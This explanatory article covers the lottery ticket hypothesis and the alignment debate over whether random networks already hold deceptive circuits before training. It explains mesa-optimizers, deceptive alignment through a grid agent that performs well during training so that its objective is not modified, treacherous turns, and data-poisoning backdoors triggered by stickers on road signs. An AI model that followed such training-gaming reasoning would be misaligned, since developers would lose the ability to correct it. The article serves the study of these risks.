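# The lottery ticket hypothesis in alignment arguments about circuits present before training

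## Subnetworks, pruning and what the lottery ticket hypothesis says

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large neural network, while its weights are still random, already contains a much smaller network that would perform as well as the whole if trained alone. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed it in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* after experiments on image-recognition networks. The name compares the smaller networks inside a large one to lottery tickets, because there are an enormous number of them and at least one happens to start with good random weights.

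Some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, take the lottery ticket hypothesis to mean that training mostly picks out and strengthens pieces of a network that exist before training begins. If so, pieces that pursue goals of their own, or that would behave well only during training, could be present from the start, and careful training would come too late to keep them out. This reading goes far beyond Frankle and Carbin's 2018 experiments, which used networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs.

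### Weights, masks and subnetworks

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a simple nonlinear step (most commonly, replacing negative sums with zero). Before training, a program sets the weights to random values, called the initialization, typically drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.

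Training then adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The program runs some examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For each weight, it calculates which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

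Consider a network small enough to write down, with two inputs, two hidden neurons A and B, and one output. It has six weights. (The numbers are invented, and real networks also have constant terms, left out here.)

| Connection | Initial weight | After training | Mask | Pruned and reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 → A | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| input 2 → A | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| input 1 → B | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
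| input 2 → B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A → output | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B → output | −0.3 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.3 |

With the initial weights and both inputs equal to 1, neuron A computes 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and neuron B computes 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The output is 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.17.

A subnetwork is the same network with some of its weights fixed at zero. The mask is the list of zeros and ones that records which weights are kept. Multiplying each initial weight in the table by its mask entry gives the last column, and for the same inputs that subnetwork outputs 0.24. Each of the six weights can be kept or removed independently, so there are 2⁶ = 64 subnetworks, counting the whole network and the empty one. A network with $N$ weights has $2^N$ subnetworks. For the main network in Frankle and Carbin's paper, which has about 266,000 weights, that number has about 80,000 digits.

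### The experiment

Engineers had known for decades that they could remove, or prune, most of a trained network's weights, often more than 90%, without losing accuracy. But the smaller network that remained seemed hard to train from scratch. When they gave it new random weights and trained it again, it ended up less accurate than the original. Frankle and Carbin wanted to know why training seemed to need a large network when the result could be small. Their procedure differs from ordinary pruning only in its fourth step.

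1. Initialize a network at random, and save a copy of the initial weights $\theta_0$.
2. Train it.
3. Remove the weights that are now closest to zero. In the toy table these are 0.1 and −0.2. The weights that remain determine the mask $m$.
4. Reset every surviving weight to the value it had in $\theta_0$.
5. Train this subnetwork by itself, with the removed weights fixed at zero.

For comparison, they also trained the same subnetwork from fresh random weights. If only the pattern of connections mattered, both versions should perform equally well.

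One can prune all at once, but Frankle and Carbin got better results by repeating the loop many times and removing a modest share of the surviving weights on each pass, a method called iterative magnitude pruning. Finding a heavily pruned network this way takes fifteen or more complete training runs. In an interview with Scallan (2026) for *Embracing empiricism*, Frankle still called the method the gold standard and said he had seen no replacement, though he also tells people who work on the problem to find something more relevant. He added that nobody can find the small network without first training the big one.

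The formal version of the hypothesis is short. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on input $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $m\odot\theta_0$ for the initial weights multiplied entry by entry by the mask. Suppose the full network, trained from $\theta_0$, reaches its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples kept out of training) at step $j$, with accuracy $a$ on a further set of test examples. Suppose the subnetwork $f(x; m\odot\theta_0)$, trained alone on the same data with $m$ fixed, reaches its own lowest validation loss at step $j'$ with accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis is that there exists a mask $m$ for which

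$$j' \le j, \qquad a' \ge a, \qquad \lVert m\rVert_0 \ll |\theta|,$$

where $\lVert m\rVert_0$ counts the ones in the mask and $|\theta|$ counts all the weights. In words, some much smaller subnetwork, started from its original values, gets at least as accurate in at most as many steps. A subnetwork of that kind is a winning ticket.

The clearest results come from LeNet-300-100, a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each pruning pass removed a fifth of the surviving weights in each layer, or a tenth in the output layer. Frankle and Carbin measured training speed by the step at which validation loss was lowest, after which a network is mostly fitting quirks of its training images, and averaged the results over five runs.

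Seven pruning passes leave 21.1% of the weights, roughly 56,000. The winning ticket at that size reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. As pruning continued, accuracy rose slightly further, to just over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's with 13.5% of the weights left, and then fell. It was back to the full network's level at 3.6%, which is fewer than 10,000 weights.

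The same masks with fresh random weights did worse, and got worse with every pass. With about 21% of the weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast with its original initial values as with fresh ones, and was half a percentage point more accurate. Half a point is about 50 of the 10,000 test images, so the difference in speed is more impressive. Every network that kept at least 5% of its weights eventually classified all its training images correctly, even with fresh weights, but the networks with fresh weights took longer to train and were less accurate on images they had not seen.

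In an early version of the paper, Frankle and Carbin ran a second control, keeping the winning ticket's initial values but shuffling the positions of its connections within each layer. This hurt performance slightly more than using fresh weights did. They concluded that neither the pattern of connections nor the initial values alone could explain the result. In the later version, they also drew new values from the lopsided distribution that the winning tickets' weights follow, which barely helped. The result seems to depend on having particular values on particular connections.

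The same pattern appeared, more strongly, in networks with two to six convolutional layers (the kind designed for images) trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The best winning tickets reached their lowest validation loss up to 3.5 times as fast as the full network, with accuracy gains of up to 3.5 percentage points. For two deeper networks, ResNet-18 and the 20-million-weight VGG-19, iterative pruning at the usual learning rate (the size of each training step) gave subnetworks no better than reinitialized ones. Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets again when they lowered the learning rate or raised it gradually from zero at the start of training, but for ResNet-18 they never found settings that worked at the original rate. For large networks, the 2018 form of the hypothesis needs an amendment, because the surviving weights have to be reset to their values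 from slightly after the start of training instead of their initial values, as Frankle (2023) reports in his doctoral thesis, also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The hypothesis compares two separate training runs, one of the full network and one of a subnetwork with the rest of the network removed. If the second run succeeds, it shows that the subnetwork could have learned the task on its own, but not what the subnetwork was doing while the full network trained.

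Frankle and Carbin offered a tentative view of what happens in the first training run. The early version of their paper suggests only that large networks are easier to train because they offer more combinations from which training might recover a winning ticket. The later version proposes a stronger idea, the lottery ticket conjecture, that SGD "seeks out and trains" a well-initialized subset of the full network's weights. Frankle and Carbin call the conjecture untested and repeat in their discussion that they do not show it empirically. They also leave open whether a winning ticket is necessary, or sufficient, for SGD to bring a network to a given accuracy.

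Writers have since conflated the two claims. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an explainer written for the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes both and notes that the conjecture is the more interesting one for understanding training. It then uses the name "lottery ticket hypothesis" for the conjecture, which it describes as the convention in both the research literature and the forum. Under the conjecture, SGD simultaneously identifies the subnetworks that happen to be trainable, trains and amplifies them, and dampens the others. When the phrase appears in an alignment argument, it therefore often refers to this conjecture rather than to the claim the experiments support.

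In the toy network above, the masked subnetwork's output was 0.24, a number that appears nowhere in the full network's calculation of 0.17. Neuron A has the value 0.7 in the full network but would have the value 0.9 in the subnetwork, because in the full network it also receives a contribution from input 2. In general, according to the explainer, a neuron's output combines the contributions of every subnetwork that does not mask that neuron out, and there are exponentially many of those. A winning ticket is therefore a set of weights that would behave in a certain way if the other weights were absent. Within the full network, it has no separate output that training could reward. The conjecture might still be true, since training could shrink the other weights until the ticket's behaviour appears in the full network's output. But supporting it requires evidence about the full network as it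 trains, which the prune-and-reset experiment does not provide.

### Being trainable and being trained

Even within the hypothesis proper it is easy to slip from "this subnetwork can learn the task" to "this subnetwork can already do the task". The formal statement concerns only the first. Both $j'$ and $a'$ describe the ticket after training, and a ticket that began by guessing at random would satisfy it perfectly well. (Later work did turn up subnetworks that perform above chance with no training of their weights, but nothing in the definition of a winning ticket asks for that.)

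Frankle and Carbin considered one possible explanation for their results, that a winning ticket's initial weights are close to their final values, so that in the extreme case the ticket is already trained. They found the opposite in their MNIST network, where the weights that ended up in the winning ticket moved further during training than the other weights, and mostly away from zero. They point out that their method builds in some of this difference, because it keeps the weights that end up large and so favours weights that have grown. Even so, training changed the ticket's weights and tended to enlarge them, which one would not expect if the ticket had been a finished solution from the start.

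Two smaller experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, Frankle and Carbin noticed that weights with small initial values rarely end up in a winning ticket (the first hidden layer was an exception under one of their optimizers), so they tried removing the smallest weights before training. The resulting networks performed even worse than winning tickets whose weights had been replaced with new random values. This suggests that initial sizes alone do not identify a winning ticket, and that the mask carries information from training. In the second, they added random noise to a winning ticket's initial values. Noise with half the spread of the initial weights made almost no difference. Noise with three times the spread hurt the ticket's performance, but it still beat the reinitialized control. A precise calculation already encoded in the weights would presumably not survive that much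 noise, though a rough head start could.

Frankle and Carbin could only guess what the head start consists of. They suggested that the initial values might place the subnetwork in a region of the loss landscape (the surface one gets by plotting the loss against the weights) where the chosen optimizer makes good progress. If so, a ticket is lucky relative to a particular optimizer and dataset, and its initial values are a good starting point from which the subnetwork still has to be trained.

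### Circuits, mesa-optimizers and deceptive alignment

The alignment argument concerns circuits, which are defined more strictly than subnetworks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a "computational subgraph of a neural network", made up of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity that stands for something, such as a curve or a dog's head. Their standard example comes from a trained image-recognition network, in which certain neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. The weights that feed these neurons from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer are strongly positive along the shape of that same curve, so one can tell from the weights how the neurons detect it. Olah and colleagues also set such weights by hand, and the result largely mimicked the original neurons.

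Usage has broadened since then. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow a circuit's nodes to be whole components of a model as well as features, provided that together they contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. They describe work in which researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces some ability, and count the search a success if that set recovers the model's performance on examples that exercise the ability. On either usage, a subnetwork counts as a circuit only if it already computes something specific. Any mask yields a subnetwork, and nearly all of the $2^N$ subnetworks compute nothing that anyone could name. Since winning tickets are defined by what they would become under training, finding them in random networks does not show that those networks contain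 circuits, let alone dangerous ones.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplies the vocabulary for the dangerous kind of subnetwork. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through weights. If the network it produces also runs a search, for example to plan a route, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Its objective is whatever happened to work in training, which may differ from the one the programmers used to train it. Deceptive alignment is a special case of this mismatch, in which the mesa-optimizer models the training objective and performs well on it so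 that training won't change its own objective.

Their example is an agent on a 3 × 3 grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can alter the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training replaces its objective with A, and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can go to B on the remaining three. An agent that knows all this and can compare the totals will therefore go to A on the first two runs.

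Hubinger and colleagues list three requirements for deceptive behaviour. The system must have an objective that extends across updates to its weights, it must be able to model that a training process is selecting it for some objective and have an idea of what that objective is, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. They use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a neural network that implements an optimization process, not a subsystem or subagent that has emerged inside the network. Anyone who claims that a random network contains deceptive circuits before its first update is applying the idea to parts of a network, so they cannot simply borrow this definition. They have to explain what it would take for a part, surrounded by all the other weights, to have an objective and act on it.

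## The argument that deceptive circuits exist before training

The lottery ticket hypothesis entered alignment debates largely through a two-sentence paraphrase by Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting and safety. In 2020 he asked on LessWrong whether the hypothesis supports the idea that AI will keep improving as networks get bigger. He wrote that a random network contains a subnetwork that is "already decent at the task", and that training reinforces it while dampening all the others so that they don't interfere. Wentworth (2021) quoted this as an apt description in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* and built his own proposal on it.

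Kokotajlo's paraphrase differs from the original in two ways. First, Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets match the full network after being trained in isolation, but may be useless before training. Second, Kokotajlo's sentence about reinforcing and dampening describes the full network's training run, about which Frankle and Carbin offered only an untested conjecture. One reader of Wentworth's post objected to the paraphrase because the experiment never showed SGD finding a ticket. The subnetwork's weights may change differently when the full network is trained than when the subnetwork is trained alone.

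Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) acknowledge in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* that Kokotajlo later added his own doubts to the 2020 post. By then the picture had spread widely. They searched some 2,500 papers that cite Frankle and Carbin, added examples from blogs and lecture slides, and printed forty quotations that they think encourage a misleading view of why large networks succeed. The quotations include Kokotajlo's sentences, lines from Wentworth and the LessWrong explainer, and four passages by Frankle and Carbin themselves.

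The lottery ticket hypothesis was attractive partly because it seemed to explain so much. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, the first author of the paper on mesa-optimizers, used it to explain double descent. In this pattern, a network's errors on new examples first fall as the network gets bigger, then rise around the size at which it can only just fit all its training examples, and then fall again. Hubinger guessed that a network at that size has to use all its weights, including badly initialized ones that do harm, while a much larger network has spare capacity, so SGD can concentrate on the winning tickets and ignore everything else. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a survey for alignment researchers that quotes this passage, calls the explanation speculative and notes that it works only if the conjecture is true.

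The same survey describes an attempt to explain how networks acquire circuits whose parts are useless separately. An induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, has two components, and each lowers the loss only if the other is present. It is hard to see how gradient descent would start building such a circuit. But if the random network happens to contain a rough version of one component, the other becomes slightly useful, and improving either one makes it more useful to improve the other. This is a reasonable argument for caring about what a network contains before training, though it requires only a rough version of one component, not a working circuit.

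Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought the answer to Kokotajlo's original question about size depended on how ticket quality is distributed. If it follows a bell curve, adding tickets improves the best one only slowly, whereas if the distribution has a long tail, extra tickets help much more. Another reader replied that the number of subnetworks grows exponentially with the size of the network, so even a bell curve might be enough. None of them was discussing deception at this point, but if the number of subnetworks guarantees that a large network contains a good ticket, the same reasoning raises the question of whether it also guarantees a deceptive one.

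### Selection and construction

Wentworth did not believe Kokotajlo's paraphrase as stated. He doubted that any present-day network contains a dog recognizer before training. He proposed a different set of tickets, the parameter tangent space, which is the set of functions one gets by treating the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their initial values. A reader asked how this space divides into tickets, and how the proposal differed from the original hypothesis if the tickets were still subnetworks. Wentworth replied that subnetworks hardly matter in his version, and offered a generalization that covers both his version and the original.

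Wentworth placed a theory in the lottery ticket family if, under it, initialization fixes a set of models (the tickets, which could be subnetworks or anything else) and SGD mostly raises the weight of one and lowers the weight of the others. He called this selection, and contrasted it with construction, in which training builds a model step by step from parts that did not previously form one. He said that selection is the property that mainly matters for inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained model's own objective to match the one its developers trained it on.

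He gave one example of each. His example of selection is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no real computer could run in full. It starts with every possible computer program and gives a program $p$ that is $|p|$ bits long an initial weight of $2^{-|p|}$, so that shorter programs count for more. As data come in, it throws out the programs that predicted wrongly and lets the rest vote according to their weights. Suppose that $p$ and $q$ have both predicted all the data $x$ correctly so far. Then

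$$\frac{w(p\mid x)}{w(q\mid x)}=\frac{2^{-|p|}}{2^{-|q|}}=2^{|q|-|p|},$$

and $x$ has dropped out of the right-hand side. Now let $q$ be an honest predictor, and let $p$ be the same program with 20 extra bits of instructions to start giving misleading predictions on a certain date. On the first day $p$ has about a millionth of $q$'s weight. On the eve of the date it still has about a millionth, whether the method has seen ten observations or ten trillion. Deceptive programs are there from the start, in Wentworth's words, and no quantity of data from before the date will remove this one.

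His example of construction is biological evolution. The first living things did not pursue goals in any interesting sense, and natural selection took a very long time to build organisms that make plans. The term "construction" is awkward here because the mechanism is natural selection, but it applies because the planners were not among the candidates at the outset. Someone who wanted to prevent planners from arising would have had ages to intervene before any existed.

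If training resembles evolution, there is a period when the network contains nothing deceptive, and developers can use that period to shape what develops later. If training resembles Solomonoff induction, there is no such period, and safety depends entirely on whether the training data is enough to distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

Accounts of training tend to mix selection and construction. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes training as picking out certain subnetworks and amplifying them, but adds that the winner is not already trained and merely has some property that makes it efficient to train. In that account, SGD selects a subnetwork and then still has to build the circuit. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, use the term "structured selection" for something similar in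 a toy model, where training completes some rough precursors of features and rejects others. A deceptive circuit could also be partly present before training, which raises the question of how much of one a random network could hold and how much training would have to add.

In the extreme version of the lottery picture, which Martinelli and colleagues describe in order to attack it, each subnetwork is a separate candidate whose success or failure is settled before training begins, and training a large network amounts to running all the candidates in parallel until one wins. As they concede, writers who use the lottery picture rarely commit to this version. However, the argument that deceptive circuits exist before training requires something fairly close to it, because it relies on the candidates having a definite character before SGD changes them.

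### Demski's two training runs

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski turned the selection account into an argument about deception. One claim he expected readers to dispute was that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that random networks "already contain deceptive agents".

1. Call the training that the developers actually carry out T.
2. Someone clever enough could devise another training run, T′, whose product does nearly or exactly what T would have taught it on all of T's examples, but behaves malignly on certain other examples.
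3. According to lottery-ticket thinking, T′ works because the random network already contains a ticket that allows it to work. T starts from the same random network, so the ticket is there too when the developers run T.
4. On T's examples this ticket scores as well as an honest one. Training on T has no reason to reject it, and may well end up with it.

If all four steps hold, developers who never intended anything malign could end up with the network that T′ would have produced. Testing the network on more examples like those in T would not reveal the difference.

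Step 2 is well supported. Demski had heard that people study such training runs but hadn't found the research, and a reader directed him to work on data poisoning. In a typical attack, someone slips doctored examples into the training data so that the finished network performs normally unless the input contains a trigger. For example, a network might classify road signs correctly but read a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. In this case, T′ contains the sticker examples that T lacks.

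If anything, step 2 is too easy to satisfy. The attacker can choose almost any trigger and almost any response, and does not need a lucky draw of initial weights. By step 3, then, a large random network contains a ticket for every one of these combinations. It contains one for misreading signs with yellow stickers and another for signs with green ones, and, if it is a language model, one for answering in rhyme whenever someone mentions pelicans. At this rate a network already contains whatever anyone could teach it. Treachery is one item on an endless list, and step 4 has to explain why training on T would arrive at that item. A tie on T's examples does not explain it, since the honest ticket and the pelican ticket are in the same tie. (Whether deceptive tickets would outnumber benign ones among those tied for first place is a dispute of its own.)

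Demski wrote that he originally devised the argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis. That form seemed to imply that random networks contain deceptive circuits, which he found "pretty silly", so he concluded that it had to be wrong. The mere existence of T′ did not seem to him a sufficient reason to expect treachery from training on T. By the time he wrote the post, he was no longer sure that the implication was silly, so he claimed only that if a certain version of the hypothesis is true, random networks already contain deceptive circuits. One can accept this conditional and still conclude, as he first did, that the version is false.

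In his post, Demski mostly argues for looser definitions than those of Hubinger and his co-authors, who call a system deceptive only if it performs well in training in order to protect its own objective. Demski prefers to use "inner optimizer" for anything that steers effectively toward an objective, even if it works like a thermostat or has merely memorized useful interventions, because he considers two equally effective systems equally worrying whatever goes on inside them. He often calls a system deceptive if it knows more than it lets on. His example is GPT-3, an early language model, which would continue a badly spelled prompt with more bad spelling although it could spell correctly. Since the practical danger is a treacherous turn, in which a system appears aligned until an opportune moment, he suggests using that pattern of behaviour as the working definition.

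The T′ ticket fits the last of these definitions but may not fit Hubinger's. A network that misreads signs with yellow stickers need not have goals or any representation of training. So even if all four steps succeed, they establish only that the network misbehaves on certain inputs. That could be very harmful, but it falls short of an agent that waits for an opportunity to act on its goals. To get such an agent, T′ would have to be a training run that produces one, and step 3 would have to show that the random network contains that much more complex ticket too.

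There is a further problem, which Demski came close to raising. He notes that people find systems that steer without searching less worrying because it is hard to see why a network would memorize effective strategies for an objective on which nobody trained it. In the four steps, only T′ trains the network on the malign objective. Anyone who claims that T might produce the same result has to explain where the skill came from, and the only available answer is that the ticket contained it from the start.

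### Basin arguments and their base case

Demski cared about the conclusion because of its implications for a family of safety proposals he called basin arguments. The basin is an imagined valley in the space of possible AI systems. A system that starts inside it rolls toward the bottom, so small errors correct themselves. In the best-known version, the basin consists of corrigible systems, which accept correction from their developers. A slightly imperfect corrigible system would let its developers fix the imperfection, and would become more corrigible as a result.

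Arguments of this type have the structure of a mathematical induction. Write $\theta_t$ for the network's weights after $t$ updates.

- **Base case:** the network with weights $\theta_0$ is not deceptive.
- **Inductive step:** if the network with weights $\theta_t$ is not deceptive, then neither is the network with weights $\theta_{t+1}$.

If the network is not deceptive at the start and each training update keeps it that way, it is never deceptive, however long training lasts. Developers might attempt the second part, the inductive step, by using the current model's honest answers about itself to decide on the next update, which is sensible as long as the answers are honest. Demski observed that most proposals concentrate on this step and say little about the starting point, possibly because their proposers assume that a random network is at least not actively deceptive. If that assumption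 is wrong, even a flawless inductive step does not rule out deception.

The base case seems safe because a random network outputs noise, which deceives nobody. The four steps threaten it only if a deceptive part can spoil the inductive step before it has any control over the output. Demski suggested this could happen under the ensemble learning hypothesis, which holds that a big network works as a large ensemble of hypotheses and that learning sorts through them to find a good one. If this is right, a network big enough to learn either honest or deceptive behaviour would represent both from the beginning, so a training method that relies on there being no deception yet could never get started. Demski added that this was "obviously a bit sloppy".

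One reader replied that it depends on how much deceptiveness it takes to hijack the training. The usual reason for expecting SGD to preserve deception is that making a deceptive model slightly less deceptive would raise the loss. But this applies only to a model that is already good at deception. Someone who lies badly gains nothing by lying, and so has no incentive to practise. If a random network contains only a trace of deception, many small updates should lower the loss without strengthening the trace, and some should weaken it. Demski agreed, and said his point was that training methods differ in how much deception they can tolerate at the start, and that anyone making a basin argument has to address this. This claim is much weaker than the claim that random networks contain deceptive agents, and it doesn't depend on the four steps.

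Demski returned to the question in a later exchange about what he calls builder/breaker reasoning, in which one side proposes an argument for why an AI system would be safe and the other looks for plausible counterexamples. A sceptic had conjectured that a network that had just learned to imitate data would not model its own training process in any detail. Demski thought this was reasonable for small networks. In networks above a certain size, however, he thought random subnetworks would already embody both the wanted and the unwanted hypothesis, so developers would need gradients that point specifically toward the wanted one and away from the other.

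The sceptic accepted for the sake of argument that some such subnetwork exists, but denied that this matters much. Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of change. Early in training, this favours simple features that many examples use, such as edge detectors in an image network, and those features then influence everything that training builds on them. He allowed that a network might eventually model its training and deceive its developers, but not right away. He also objected that the argument singles out one candidate, when early gradients could strengthen an enormous range of motives and internal structures. A network at that stage has no access to the loss function or the gradients, and no record of past examples beyond what its weights retain. He added that the same argument applies to any loss function, including a perfect one. He granted that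 this did not make the argument less credible, but he did not think Demski really believed that no loss function would be safe.

Demski thought the disagreement depended on simplicity. If training favored solutions that were simple by some measure, and that measure reliably ruled out models of the training process, he would consider the problem of deceptive inner optimizers basically solved. He doubted that the obvious measures would rule these models out, because the shortest program that fits a great deal of data from our universe quite plausibly contains a model of that universe, and small circuits that perform complex tasks are also likely to model the world in some depth. In his view, nobody had yet made an argument from simplicity work, though he did not think the approach was obviously wrong. He expected developers to need loss functions that depend on the network's internals as well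 as its outputs.

Both of them had changed their arguments since the original post. In the four steps, training on T might pick the malign ticket because nothing distinguishes it from an honest one. In the later exchange, they discussed what might distinguish the two, such as simplicity or how early in training something becomes useful. The base case now depended on the order in which training strengthens circuits, which could not be determined by listing the circuits in the random network.

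### Whether T′ finds the ticket malign or makes it so

Kokotajlo responded to Demski's argument with two suggestions. The first was that benign tickets might outnumber the deceptive one and so control the network's behaviour. Demski thought this could be a fine way to secure the base case if the mathematics worked out. The second concerned the meaning of step 3. Kokotajlo suggested that the ticket that lets T′ work might not be deceptive until T′ makes it so.

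He illustrated this with brainwashing. Suppose someone could brainwash you to turn murderous on hearing a codeword, and otherwise behave exactly as you always have. Then the "ticket" that makes this possible is already inside you. But the ticket is simply you, and hearing the codeword today would do nothing, because nobody has brainwashed you.

The four steps can be checked against the road-sign network. If T′ succeeds in teaching the network to misread signs with stickers, then by the lottery ticket hypothesis proper, the random network contains a subnetwork that could learn T′'s task if trained alone. Before training, this subnetwork cannot read any signs, with or without stickers. If the network is trained on T instead, no example teaches it to respond to a sticker by reporting a speed limit, because no sign in T has a sticker. Some peculiar response to stickers may emerge as a side effect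 of learning to read ordinary signs, but there is no reason to expect the particular response that the attacker had in mind. The network can therefore contain the ticket for T′ from the start and still not learn the malign behaviour when trained on T.

Kokotajlo's own paraphrase is more worrying. If winning tickets are already decent at their tasks, the ticket for T′ already has some tendency to misread signs with stickers, and training on T might preserve that tendency while improving the rest. It is hard to say how much of it would survive, since training on T neither rewards nor penalizes it.

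Demski accepted the objection for the original hypothesis and said that it would alleviate the concern, but he added that the objection seems less consistent with the tangent-space version. In that version, a ticket is a complete function whose output is fixed in advance for every possible input, including inputs with stickers. If T′ ends at one of these functions, then that function was already in the set of tickets before training began, including its malign behaviour, and T′ only selected it. SGD discards the tickets that fail to match the data and picks more or less at random among the rest. T would discard neither the honest function nor the treacherous one. A later commenter called the tangent-space version "scarier" for this reason.

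Whether the four-step argument works depends on which version of the hypothesis step 3 uses. It fails with the version that Frankle and Carbin tested, in which the ticket is a capacity to learn. It works best with the version that doesn't involve subnetworks.

### Three senses of "present at initialization"

Much of this disagreement arises because the participants use the word "present" in at least three ways. The random six-weight network from the table of masks illustrates them when both inputs equal 1. If "present" means computed by the network as it is, only one answer is present, 0.17. If it also covers answers obtained by removing weights, such as 0.24, at most 64 are present, because there are only 64 masks. If it covers answers in the tangent space, every number is present, because changing the weight from neuron A to the output can produce any answer. For example, raising that weight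 by 1 raises the answer by 0.7, to 0.87.

In the most demanding sense, a circuit exists before training only if its function is **computed by the running network**. When Wentworth denied that random networks contain dog recognizers, he meant that no neuron in them activates in response to dogs. He thought the lottery picture needs this sense, because SGD strengthens a neuron for recognizing dogs only if its activity is already related to dogs. He found it implausible that random networks contain such neurons because there are so many possible functions. With $n$ yes-or-no inputs there are $2^{2^n}$ different yes-or-no functions. For ten inputs that is $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits, and no network will ever have enough neurons to compute more than a tiny fraction of them. Dog recognizers are more special than random functions, but he thought they were not special enough to overcome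 numbers that large. Very small circuits are more plausible, and some random neurons probably do detect edges from the start.

One participant in the discussion thought that requiring a single neuron was too strict, because if some weighted sum of neurons tracks dogs, gradient descent could find the right weights easily enough. Wentworth accepted something like this. Even so, a circuit that detects when it is in training and adjusts its behaviour is presumably much more complicated than a dog recognizer, and nobody in these exchanges gave a reason to expect one to be "present" in this sense.

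If a circuit counts as present whenever pruning could produce it, the counting favours the claim that deceptive circuits exist before training, because a network has so many subnetworks. The same participant cited a theorem to the effect that a random network need not be enormously larger than a given circuit to contain an approximation of it, but added that gradient descent might not easily find a circuit that is present in this sense. Wentworth's reply centres on that reservation. The neurons of a hidden dog recognizer do not respond to dogs until their connections to the rest of the network are cut, and until then nothing makes SGD favour them.

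A thought experiment from the discussion under Wentworth's post makes the same point. It involves a network with several parallel connections between every pair of neurons, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Keeping the 1 and the 4 and deleting the rest gives a total weight of 5. By choosing which connections to keep for each pair, one can produce any circuit with that number of neurons, including deceptive circuits and chess programs. Yet it seems wrong to say that the original network contains anything useful, because all the information is in the choice of what to delete.

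**Contained in the tangent space.** In this sense, a network contains every function that changing its initial weights could produce if its output depended linearly on them. Wentworth settled on this sense because he believed that training barely moves large networks from their initial weights, so that SGD searches roughly this set of functions. If he is right, this is the only sense in which a circuit could be both easy to find at initialization and reachable by training, and steps 3 and 4 of Demski's argument would be about the same object. But containing a function in this sense means very little. One critic of the argument remarked that a rock also contains deceptive agents if it is regarded as a giant mixture of computations. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because training picks one function out of the network's mixture and no similar process acts on a rock. Anyone making the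 argument still has to show that training would pick a deceptive function.

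## Whether the pruning experiments show that training selects a subnetwork

Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher who had studied machine learning as a PhD student, disputed the inference that if a random network contains a subnetwork that could learn the task alone, then gradient descent finds and strengthens this subnetwork when it trains the whole network. He did so in the comments on Kokotajlo's *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?* (2020), the post that Wentworth quoted.

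### Filan's objection

The exchange began when another reader, Jack R, remarked that Frankle and Carbin did not seem to have tested a subnetwork with its original random weights, so they had not shown that such a subnetwork is "already decent" before training. Filan agreed. Kokotajlo replied that later papers did show this, and quoted three abstracts about subnetworks that perform well with untrained weights. Filan pointed out that none of the three abstracts contained the claim that training reinforces those subnetworks.

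Kokotajlo thought the pruning experiments implied that training selects a subnetwork. He first argued that if there is a good ticket at the start and a good ticket at the end, the simplest explanation is that they are the same one. Filan disagreed because many different networks can do any given task well. Kokotajlo then gave a better reason. Researchers find the ticket at the start by taking the trained ticket and resetting its weights to their earlier values, so the two occupy the same connections. For them to be different, training would have to destroy the first ticket and build another in the same place.

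Filan answered that he thought this was what happened. The weights outside the ticket are about as large as those inside it, so they influence how the ticket's weights change over a long training run. He suggested working through the gradient calculation by hand to see why.

The six-weight network from the table of masks is small enough for that. With both inputs at 1, the full network outputs 0.17 and the masked subnetwork outputs 0.24. Suppose the right answer is 0.2. The full network's output is too low, so gradient descent raises the weight from neuron A to the output. The subnetwork's output is too high, so gradient descent lowers that same weight. The other three surviving weights also move in opposite directions in the two runs. I.e., after a single step, the ticket inside the full network and the ticket on its own are already diverging. (The target is invented to make the point, and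 on other targets the two would move the same way.)

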